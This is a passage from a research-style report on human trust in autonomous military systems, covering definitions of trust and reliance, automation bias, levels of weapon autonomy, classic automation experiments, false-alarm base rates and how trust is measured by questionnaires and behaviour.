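# Trust in autonomous military systems: what surveys, experiments and the operational record show

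## What it means to trust a military machine

Researchers who study trust in autonomous military systems examine when people expect a machine to perform well in war, and what they then do with its output. Armed forces already use software to find targets, advise commanders and steer weapons, and they plan to use much more of it. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach a first operating capability by October 1, 2027. How well such plans work depends partly on the people who work with the machines, because they can ignore good advice or act on bad advice.

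People seem to trust these machines more in practice than they say they do. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said that a person should always make the final decision on using lethal force. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acting as drone operators judged whether a place they had briefly seen held enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification more often than not, and in the first of two experiments their accuracy fell from about 72% to 54%.

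The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because poll respondents said what rule they wanted, while the experiment recorded how other people behaved. In the experiment, a person made every final decision to fire, as the 79% wanted, but a random opinion still swayed those decisions.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most work on automation uses the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes it as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, since people don't need to trust a machine if they can check every output without effort or if they lose nothing when it fails.

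Other researchers treat trust as an intention. In a much-cited 1995 definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called it the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, describes the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. An officer might therefore think equally well of a route planner and a targeting program but be willing to use only the route planner. This report uses "trust" to mean the attitude.

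Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or letting the machine act. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs its task under given conditions. An operator who has watched a tracking system mistake birds for drones may no longer believe its alarms but still act on them because standing orders require it. This operator relies on the system without trusting it. The system's trustworthiness depends on how often its alarms are right where the operator works, regardless of whether the operator believes or acts on them.

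Military personnel can be ordered to rely on a machine whether or not they trust it. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) writes that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than a pilot can. Pilots must follow this instruction even if they dislike it. Civilian use of AI for research is a looser parallel. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans said they had used AI to research topics, but only 21% thought they could trust its information at least most of the time.

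Operators can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Logs of what operators did are therefore weak evidence of whether they trusted a system, and questionnaires about trust don't reliably predict what they will do.

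### When trust matches performance

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the machine is. Overtrust is more trust than the machine merits, and undertrust is less. A soldier who puts little faith in a poor system therefore has calibrated trust, and persuading that soldier to trust it more would do harm. Calibration also depends on conditions. If an image recogniser works well in clear desert light but badly in snow, a crew that moves from desert to snow and trusts it as much as before will overtrust it.

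Lee and See give civilian examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are errors in behaviour. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. It can lead a person to follow the machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (an omission error). Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when that advice is better than the available alternative.

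In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) turned these ideas into a way to count responses. Their respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answers. When an AI contradicted a respondent's first answer, the researchers checked whether the advice was right and whether the respondent switched to it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
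|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (commission error) | Correct rejection |

The table is useful because it separates two errors that a single "trust score" would combine. A training course that makes people more suspicious of a machine may reduce the errors in the lower left cell but increase those in the upper right. But the scheme has limits that matter whenever a study reports a rate of automation bias.

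The table leaves out omission errors, because they happen when the machine gives no advice. It also doesn't show why people accept or reject advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that a person who rejects correct advice may distrust the machine or may simply be confident in their own first answer.

A bad outcome also doesn't always mean that the operator made a bad decision. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100, while an operator working alone is right 70 times in 100 and cannot tell the system's good advice from its bad. The operator would make 10 errors by always following the system and 30 by ignoring it, so following it is sensible. Yet any of those 10 errors that overturns a correct first answer is classified as "automation bias". Kahn and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft's features for themselves,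 but operators in combat often cannot make such a check.

### From advice to autonomy

How much a person has to trust a machine depends on how much of the decision it takes over. States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so many writers use the terms in the Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The terms here follow the 2023 version.

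A **decision-support system** recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces reportedly used to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran. Its users have to trust what the software shows them and trust that it has left out nothing important.

With a **human-approved weapon**, a person must approve each attack. Writers call this a "human in the loop", and it roughly matches the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category, in which an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets by themselves. The operator still decides whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

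A **human-supervised weapon** can attack by itself while a person, called the "human on the loop", watches and can intervene. Patriot air-defence batteries have an automatic mode of this kind, for use against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. The operator then has to notice within seconds if something has gone wrong, rather than judge each target.

An **autonomous weapon** is one that, in the Pentagon's words, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that searches an area and destroys itself in striking what it finds. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets with no link to an operator. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on enemy radars, arguably meets the same definition, and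 it dates from the early 1990s, before the current wave of AI. Operators have to decide whether to trust such a weapon before they launch it, because nobody can correct it afterwards.

The borders between these levels are not firm. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator *on* the loop, so the same drone can fall into either of two levels depending on how a military runs it. The scope of a human's approval can also be unclear. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval covers hunting the tanks individually. CSIS would treat the software that selects targets as part of the weapon, which would reclassify some of today's decision-support systems. This complicates research on trust, because two respondents who read the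 words "autonomous weapon" may have quite different machines in mind.

The labels also describe who has the power to decide, but they are a poor guide to how well that person uses it. The volunteers in the drone experiment, for example, were in the loop throughout. Kahn argues that a human in the loop gives a "false sense of security" because the person can rely on the machine's judgement while formally keeping the decision.

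### Whose trust

An operator, a commander and a citizen can each say that they distrust a weapon and mean different things by it.

Operators ask whether the machine will work in the situation they are in. They see individual outputs, can sometimes check them against their own observations or other sensors, and may die if an output is wrong. Their trust can therefore change with experience.

A commander decides whether to use a system at all, and under what rules. Because commanders may never see most of a system's outputs, they have to trust the tests it passed and the crews who run it, as well as the machine itself. A commander who trusts a system can also order others to rely on it. If procedures direct soldiers to believe an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues blame the organisation rather than any one operator's bias. Commanders and operators also have a personal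 stake in these decisions, since Kahn expects militaries to hold them to account for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when ships run aground.

Most citizens will never operate a military machine, so they have little chance to rely on one as an operator does. Instead, they accept or reject its use. They may ask whether a weapon works, but also whether anyone should be allowed to use it, and better performance does not settle the second question. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) separates principled opposition, the view that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, from opposition that depends on expected results such as civilian harm.

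The February poll covered both. In it, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision, and 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight. If everyone answered both questions, at least 54% agreed with both statements, but the totals don't show which concern mattered more to them. Some distrust may be of the people using AI rather than of the machine. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents doing it.

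No one kind of evidence covers all three groups. Opinion surveys mostly reach citizens and record attitudes. Survey experiments randomly vary what respondents read, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to differences in the text. A conjoint experiment varies many features of a described system at once and estimates the effect of each. Behavioural experiments record reliance, and experimenters can tell good reliance from bad because they know the right answer, but participants usually face no real danger. Accident investigations cover trained operators in real danger, but they begin from a failure, so they leave out the many times when following the machine was right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on such investigations for cars, airliners and air defence. Reports on systems in service come closest to everyday military use, but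 a researcher can't fill in the four cells for such a system without knowing how often its advice was right, and outsiders seldom know that.

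## How trust in a machine forms and fails

Much of the theory that later studies test comes from civilian experiments in which people ran simulated factories. Muir, who began this work in the 1980s, asked whether theories of trust between people also fit machines. In one such theory, which Lee and See recount, people in close relationships first trust a partner because they can predict what the partner will do, later because the partner has proved dependable, and finally out of faith. Muir expected operators to go through similar stages with a machine.

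### The pasteurisation experiments

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray tested Muir's ideas on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave a pump on automatic or run it by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they distrusted it.

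Operators who lost trust in one function of a component also trusted its other function less, but they didn't trust a separate component any less. If soldiers react the same way, a crew that sees a radar misjudge altitudes may start to doubt its speed readings but still trust the launcher.

In the 1996 experiments, faith mattered early and predictability late, the reverse of what Muir had expected. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read what the automation was for before they saw it work, when they had little else to go on. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 students, and later with engineering students, and found neither Muir's order nor the reverse. How dependable the machine seemed was generally the best predictor of trust throughout, and failures had fairly small effects. The simpler finding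 that trust grows as people use a machine held up better, and error-free running restored the trust lost after faults.

Moray also worked with John Lee, the Lee of Lee and See, on a version of the plant with two pumps and a heater, each with an automatic and a manual setting. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a plant of this kind. A fault did not do all its damage at once, and its effect on trust spread over several trials. Lee and See write that a first-order differential equation can describe this lag. In its simplest form, such an equation is

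dT/dt = (P − T) / τ

Here T is the operator's current trust, P is the level of trust that the machine's present performance would eventually produce, and τ sets how quickly trust catches up. Suppose τ is three trials and the machine gets permanently worse. Trust then falls about 63% of the way to its new level in three trials and 95% in nine. If the new level is the right one, the operator overtrusts the machine until trust catches up. After a repair, the same lag produces undertrust.

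This equation treats gains and losses alike, which is too simple. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that failures lower trust much more than successes raise it. Lee and Moray also found that trust did not fully recover when a faulty controller improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller was doing.

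Trust explained only part of what the operators did. They tended to take manual control when their confidence in their own skill exceeded their trust in the controller. In John Lee's second experiment, a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias for or against automation accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers. That is a close fit for a model of human behaviour, but part of it comes from the bias terms, so the figures do not show how much trust alone explains.

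Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. They also cite a study of car navigation in which drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in the system after it made errors than drivers in an unfamiliar city did. Telling an experienced soldier more about a good aid's accuracy would therefore not help much if the soldier misjudges their own accuracy.

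### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) shifted attention from operators' feelings about automation to what they do with it, and to the people who set up their work. They define use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, often because of false alarms. In these terms, automation bias is a form of misuse and algorithm aversion is a form of disuse.

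Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a job without due regard for how people will then perform. The operator gets whatever tasks the engineers couldn't automate. For example, an army might replace three of four radar operators with software and tell the fourth to watch all the screens for the software's mistakes. If the fourth operator misses one, an investigator could record misuse, but the army made that error likely when it designed the job. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may be weak evidence of that operator's attitude.

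Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn nothing new about it and go on distrusting it. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can end up with one leaving everything on automatic and the other doing everything by hand. If a system was unreliable when people first used it, they trusted it less even after it improved.

How easily people escape this loop depends on the machine. An operator can ignore software that highlights possible targets and still notice whether its highlights are right. But when automation carries out an action, such as running a pump, the operator can see how well it performs only by letting it act. The same is true of weapons that attack by themselves, so a crew that keeps one in manual mode gets little evidence of how well the automatic mode works.

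Lee and See found that different studies put the level of reliability below which trust collapses at 90%, 70% and 60%, and concluded that no single level exists. Armies therefore can't secure trust simply by building systems above a known threshold. Predictability matters as much as the size of a fault. In the plant experiments, a small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, which operators could learn to work around.

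### What people base their trust on

Lee and See group the information that supports trust into three kinds. **Performance** is what the machine does, including its record of success. **Process** is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. **Purpose** is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. For an air-defence system, performance might be its hit rate in trials, process might be the rules it uses to tell a missile from an aircraft, and purpose might be the kind of missile it was designed to stop.

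Trust in a machine can rest on its purpose, its performance or how it works, and a person may know about one of these without the others. A soldier who has just received a new system may know its purpose from a briefing but have seen none of its performance. Another may have watched it succeed a hundred times against one kind of target but, without knowing how it works, be unable to guess how it will handle a different kind. Research on trust between people suggests that trust is fragile when it has only one basis and fairly stable when it has several. Lee and See use this to explain why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others.

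The processes that perform best may be the hardest to understand. Lee and See therefore distinguish trustworthy automation, which works well, from "trustable" automation, which people can judge accurately. They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine could sometimes be the better choice because its operators would know when to rely on it.

Besides weighing this information, people judge a machine by its category or reputation and respond to it emotionally. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled this effect. What soldiers tell each other about their equipment may be just as inaccurate.

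Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust in automation into three kinds, according to its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with culture, age or personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the operator's self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from experience or reputation, and includes what people believe before they use a system and what they conclude from watching it. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) describes this framework as the most detailed on how trust in a machine might depend on the field in which it works, such as consumer goods or the military.

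The scheme helps explain why polls and experiments can disagree. Someone who has never seen a military machine work can answer a poll only from disposition, the scenario in the question and what they have heard, whereas an operator who has completed fifty trials has learned something about one system. There is no strong reason to expect the poll respondent's answer to predict the operator's.

### Why the right average is not enough

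Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a machine's accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% and an operator's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. **Specificity** can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity means trusting each function according to its own merits, and temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the machine's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next.

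An example shows why these properties matter. Suppose an aid that identifies aircraft is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 60% of the time when an enemy jams its signals. Each condition accounts for half of all cases. The operator, working alone, is right 80% of the time in both.

| What the operator does | Clear | Jamming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
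| Never follows the aid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follows it only in clear conditions | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Follows it only under jamming | 80% | 60% | 70% |

An operator who believes the aid is right 77.5% of the time has the right average level of trust. But if the operator holds that same belief in both conditions, it makes sense to ignore the aid, because the operator working alone is right 80% of the time. The operator then loses the 7.5 percentage points that selective use would have added. A questionnaire that asked only about overall trust would not detect this problem.

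The operator can gain from the aid even if they recognise jamming only slightly better than chance. Suppose they judge the condition correctly with probability *q*, whichever condition it is, and follow the aid whenever they think conditions are clear. Their overall accuracy is then 70% plus *q* times 17.5 percentage points, which is higher than their accuracy without the aid when *q* exceeds about 57%. Below that, they follow the aid too often under jamming and would do better alone. Armies can try to raise *q* through training and display design, which may help more than raising or lowering trust in general.

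The example generously assumes that every error is equally bad and that someone has measured the aid under realistic jamming. An enemy also has reason to choose conditions in which the aid fails, so the even split between clear and jammed cases may not last.

### Why operators may ignore an accurate detector

When threats are rare, even a detector that most people would call accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 air tracks is hostile, and a detector raises an alarm for 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. About 10 of every 11 alarms will be false.

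Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and 1% of those, or 999, also set off the alarm. The operator hears 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real:

P(hostile | alarm) = 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

About ten in every eleven of the detector's alarms are false, and there is roughly a 39% chance that all the alarms in a run of ten are false. An operator who expects the next alarm to be false therefore has well-calibrated trust in the alarms. Trust is far more warranted when the detector raises no alarm, because only one of the 98,902 tracks it does not flag is hostile.

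What the operator should do depends on the consequences of each choice. An operator who ignored every alarm would classify 99.9% of tracks correctly, compared with 99% for the detector, but would miss all 100 hostile ones. If a check reliably settles the matter, checking an alarm is worthwhile whenever missing an attack would be more than about eleven times as bad as having to make the check. Firing on the alarm alone would mean firing mostly at harmless tracks. A Patriot crew facing a fast missile may not have time to check, and would then have to either fire or ignore the alarm.

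Designers can cut false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real threats. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% with no loss of detection. Parasuraman and Riley argue that designers often set this trade-off without considering how rare the event is, which is one reason false alarms cause so much disuse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a "cry-wolf effect", in which operators who face many false alarms may come to ignore the machine's advice. It cites earlier work showing that a person with a detector may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

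Hostile tracks can also suddenly become more common. If one track in ten is hostile, as might happen during a raid, about 92% of the same detector's alarms are real. A crew that had rightly learned to discount alarms in peacetime would now be wrong to do so. Trust adjusted slowly in the pasteurisation experiments, which suggests that the crew might not change the habit in time.

### Why reliability breeds complacency

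High reliability causes a problem because operators monitor the machine less. In Muir and Moray's research, operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and in John Lee's, they more often monitored the controllers they distrusted. Operators who monitor less see fewer of the faults that occur, so their trust can keep growing when it shouldn't.

Personal experience is also a weak guide to rare failures. Suppose an operator checks 20 of a machine's outputs. If one output in ten is wrong, the operator has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, which may still be far too many for a weapon, the operator has a 98% chance of finding none.

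Workload makes complacency much worse. Lee and See report that people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many failures of a highly reliable system. The participants were novices and the failures were unrealistically frequent, but researchers later got the same result with highly experienced pilots and infrequent faults. These findings matter for armed forces because a main reason to automate a task is to free its operator for other work.

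The little evidence that Lee and See give on complacency as a character trait does not support screening out operators who seem too trusting. In one experiment, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 19%. This is only one result, and the researchers had not expected it.

Reduced monitoring may not be a mistake. Moray later argued that operators may be weighing the effort of checking against the chance of finding a fault, which is a sensible use of limited attention. On this view, an operator is complacent only if they check less often than the stakes warrant. Even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency.

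### When the machine changes its user

All of this theory assumes that researchers can know when a machine is right and that what counts as right does not change. Otherwise, they cannot say that someone trusts the machine too much. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibration well beyond the industrial tools it was developed for. They accept these assumptions for "small-world" problems, in which people can list the possible situations and outcomes, but reject them for "large-world" problems, in which people may not know all their options or may not have decided what they want.

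One example is a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI recommends the shorter one, and it is right about the length. But the path has no shelter, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the recommendation, but may have been wrong to care about length.

A further difficulty is that an AI can change the beliefs, preferences or goals by which its user judges it. For example, a staff officer might use planning software that ranks attacks by how quickly a unit can carry them out. After some months, the officer may come to judge plans mainly by speed, and so rate the software highly. The officer's trust would then match the software's apparent performance, but only because the officer's standard had shifted towards the one the software uses.

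The objection is a good one, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. A machine whose accuracy changes after a software update poses no special problem, since temporal specificity already requires trust to follow capability. Many military judgements also have answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, for example, doesn't depend on what the operator has come to want. But there is no agreed answer against which to check a decision to attack it, given the likely harm to civilians. Calibration therefore seems to fit identification well but the decision to attack only in part, which is a problem for software that helps with both.

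Benk and Sokol make a conceptual argument and do not test how far AI shifts its users' goals. They also discuss the reply that calibration may just need better mathematics. Guo and colleagues have built a mathematical model of calibration, but it assumes that we know how good or bad each outcome is, as do both worked examples above. Benk and Sokol would rather judge a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy suited them. They admit that this is hard to accept when it means calling the injured hiker's choice a success.

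Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, depart from calibration in a more practical way, aiming for trust that is "good enough" for the task. They note that the amount of trust required also changes from task to task. A team may trust a robot enough to let it search a building, but not enough to let it choose between watching a target and helping a civilian to leave. The team can then either build more trust or give a person more control, so that the task requires less trust.

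The second option is safer when the robot is the problem. Raising trust until people are willing to continue a mission would produce overtrust if the robot couldn't do the job. Webb and Hunt allow for this and would lower trust when a robot's abilities become a poor match for the task. But a team has to know how good the robot is before it can decide whether to raise or lower trust, so their approach needs calibration too.

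### Handlers of opaque machines

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with opaque military AI should start by thinking of themselves as something like dog handlers rather than as users. A dog handler can't inspect the animal's reasoning, but learns through training and long acquaintance what it will do, and answers for the results. Wood thinks the comparison makes human responsibility easier to trace. Wood grants that machines and animals differ in many ways, and offers the comparison as a step toward eventually treating such systems as collaborators.

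In Lee and See's terms, a handler has little access to process and must rely mainly on performance and purpose. That is workable but risky in new conditions, where past performance is least informative. Handlers of opaque systems would need extensive experience with the same system in varied conditions, which would be hard to get in an army that rotates its crews or often replaces its software.

Wood also questions whether a single scale of trustworthiness makes sense. Drawing on Malle and Ullman, Wood separates performance trust (whether a system is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A targeting system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles while taking no account of nearby civilians. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. Peacekeepers and a unit in a conventional war could reasonably disagree about which to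 trust.

Lee and See's definition partly covers moral trust, because it ties trust to a person's goals. If one of those goals is to spare civilians, a system that does not account for them performs badly. Lee and See are more doubtful about using moral language for machines. They argue that automation has no intentions, although it embodies those of its designers, and that people may still attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated. Moral trust in a weapon may therefore be largely trust in the people who built it and chose to use it.

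The dog comparison could make that confusion worse. Webb and Hunt warn against a similar image in their search-and-rescue example, where a person who thinks of a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, misunderstands a machine that repeats simple cycles of observing and acting. They also expect people to work with many different robots and have little chance to get to know any one of them. A handler's habits of patient observation and personal responsibility would be useful with an opaque machine, but expecting loyalty from it would be a form of overtrust.

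## How trust is measured

Trust is an attitude that researchers cannot observe directly, so they ask people about it, watch what people do with a machine, or record how their bodies react while they use it. These methods measure different things, but researchers often call all of them trust.

### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the best-known questionnaire on trust in automation from a list of words. They thought earlier questionnaires reflected their authors' theories too closely, and wanted to start from what people mean by trust. They described the work in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and the journal version appeared in 2000.

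The researchers first asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to sort 138 words by whether they related to trust, and to describe trust in their own words. Another 120 students rated the resulting 96 words by how closely each related to trust or distrust. Thirty students then each compared all 435 possible pairs of 30 of those words, and the researchers grouped the words that students had judged similar. They turned the groups into 12 statements, which people score from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some of the groups were odd, such as the one behind "The system is reliable", which included "friendship" and "love".

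The first five of the 12 statements express distrust, beginning with "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". Statements such as "I am confident in the system" come later. The last statement, "I am familiar with the system", is a poor sign of trust, since an operator can be very familiar with a system that keeps failing.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the survey skews answers toward positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The order and wording of the statements may both contribute to the bias. The survey opens with five negative statements, including one that the system is underhanded. Few people think that of a route planner, so they reject these statements, and each rejection counts as trust when researchers combine the answers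 into one score. Rejecting five criticisms in a row may also lead people to rate the machine more generously afterwards. Shuffling the statements would help with the order but not with the wording. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore poor evidence that people trust a machine. Comparing two groups who filled in the same form is safer.

According to the *Trust in Automation* entry in George Mason University's scale database (2025), the scale by Jian and colleagues meets only 6 of the 13 steps expected of a well-made questionnaire. The entry's criticisms include that the researchers tested single words but published whole statements, and that they reported no test of the finished scale's reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues had themselves called the scale a proposal, and suggested checking whether people's ratings and their use of a machine both fell when the machine's performance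 got worse.

According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues have since tested the scale on current AI applications and produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it. This is encouraging, but the intentions were self-reported and don't measure actual reliance.

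It is also unclear whether the scale measures one thing. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the two sets of word ratings had a correlation of about −0.95, but this shows only that the words have opposite meanings. Later analyses of people's answers about machines have tended to find two related factors, one for trust and one for distrust. A soldier might be confident that an armed drone will find its target but wary of standing near it, and a single score would hide this. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that Jian's scale and another common one measure different constructs, so two studies that both report "trust" may not be comparable.

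In 2016, Schaefer published a separate scale for trust in robots, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction). US Army researchers accept that both this scale and Jian's have been validated, but doubt that they are suitable for measuring trust in weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that the data behind such scales come mainly from civilians, or from young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations.

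The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the Pentagon. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) lists its nine statements. Five are about the system's performance, such as "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". Four are about the user's understanding of it, such as "I understand the system's limitations".

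TOAST is shorter than Jian's scale and has no items about whether software is deceptive or has integrity. Its weakness is the four statements about understanding the system. A soldier who knows exactly why a bad drone keeps failing should agree with all four but should not trust the drone. Understanding a system may help people calibrate their trust in it, but adding understanding to a trust score makes the total hard to interpret.

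### Behaviour

Experimenters who study advice usually ask people for an answer, show them the machine's answer and then let them revise their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI at the right times, and 20 of them used some version of this sequence. Recording the first answer lets researchers distinguish people who followed the machine from those who would have given the same answer anyway.

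The simplest measure is how often people switch to the machine's answer, but researchers define this in different ways. Raees and Papangelis describe a "switch fraction", the share of all decisions that people change after seeing the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a "switch rate", which covers only the decisions where the person and the machine initially disagreed. If someone initially disagrees with a machine in 30 of 100 trials and switches in 15 of them, the switch fraction is 15% and the switch rate is 50%.

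When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move toward the advice. The usual formula for this **weight of advice** is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an officer estimates that a column has 40 vehicles, the software estimates 60, and the officer settles on 50. The officer has moved 10 vehicles out of a possible 20 toward the advice, so the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely. The weight can't be calculated when the first estimate matches the advice, because the denominator is zero. A group average of 0.5 might mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group accepted it in full and half ignored it.

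None of these measures can detect omission errors. For alarms, researchers have to examine responses to alerts and to silence separately. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, explains that false alarms mainly weaken people's response to alerts, while missed threats mainly weaken their trust that silence means there is no threat.

Researchers can study how operators respond when a system gives no alert by recording how often the operators check the raw data or how long they look at the machine's display. But a heavy workload also reduces checking, so less monitoring does not always mean more trust.

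Takeover time, which is how long someone takes to assume control after an alert or a failure, has the same ambiguity. A slow takeover might come from trust in the machine, distraction or badly placed controls. The measure is still useful for weapons that a person supervises, because someone who reacts too late can't stop an attack, whatever the reason. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists response time among the behaviours that suit aviation research, along with overriding a machine, accepting its recommendations and handing it a task that the operator could do by hand.

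### How the denominator changes an error rate

The same experiment can produce different rates of automation bias, depending on which trials researchers count. Suppose participants complete 200 trials, and the machine gives wrong advice in 100 of them. If participants follow the wrong advice 20 times, the rate is 10% of all trials but 20% of the trials in which the advice was wrong.

The 10% figure depends heavily on how often the experimenters had the machine give wrong advice. If it had been wrong in only 20 of the 200 trials and participants had followed the wrong advice just as readily, they would have made four errors, or 2% of all trials. The share of wrong-advice trials in which participants followed the advice is therefore a better measure for comparing studies. The share of all trials is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a particular crew and machine will make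 this error, provided that the machine fails as often in service as it did in the experiment.

Participants' answers before they see the advice complicate the count further. Suppose that in 12 of the 20 errors, the participant had already chosen the same wrong answer that the advice gave. Suppose also that in the other 88 trials with wrong advice, the participant was right at first but switched to the wrong answer in eight.

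| What researchers count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong recommendations followed | All 200 trials | 10% |
| 20 wrong recommendations followed | 100 trials with wrong advice | 20% |
| 8 right answers abandoned | 88 trials with wrong advice and a right first answer | 9% |

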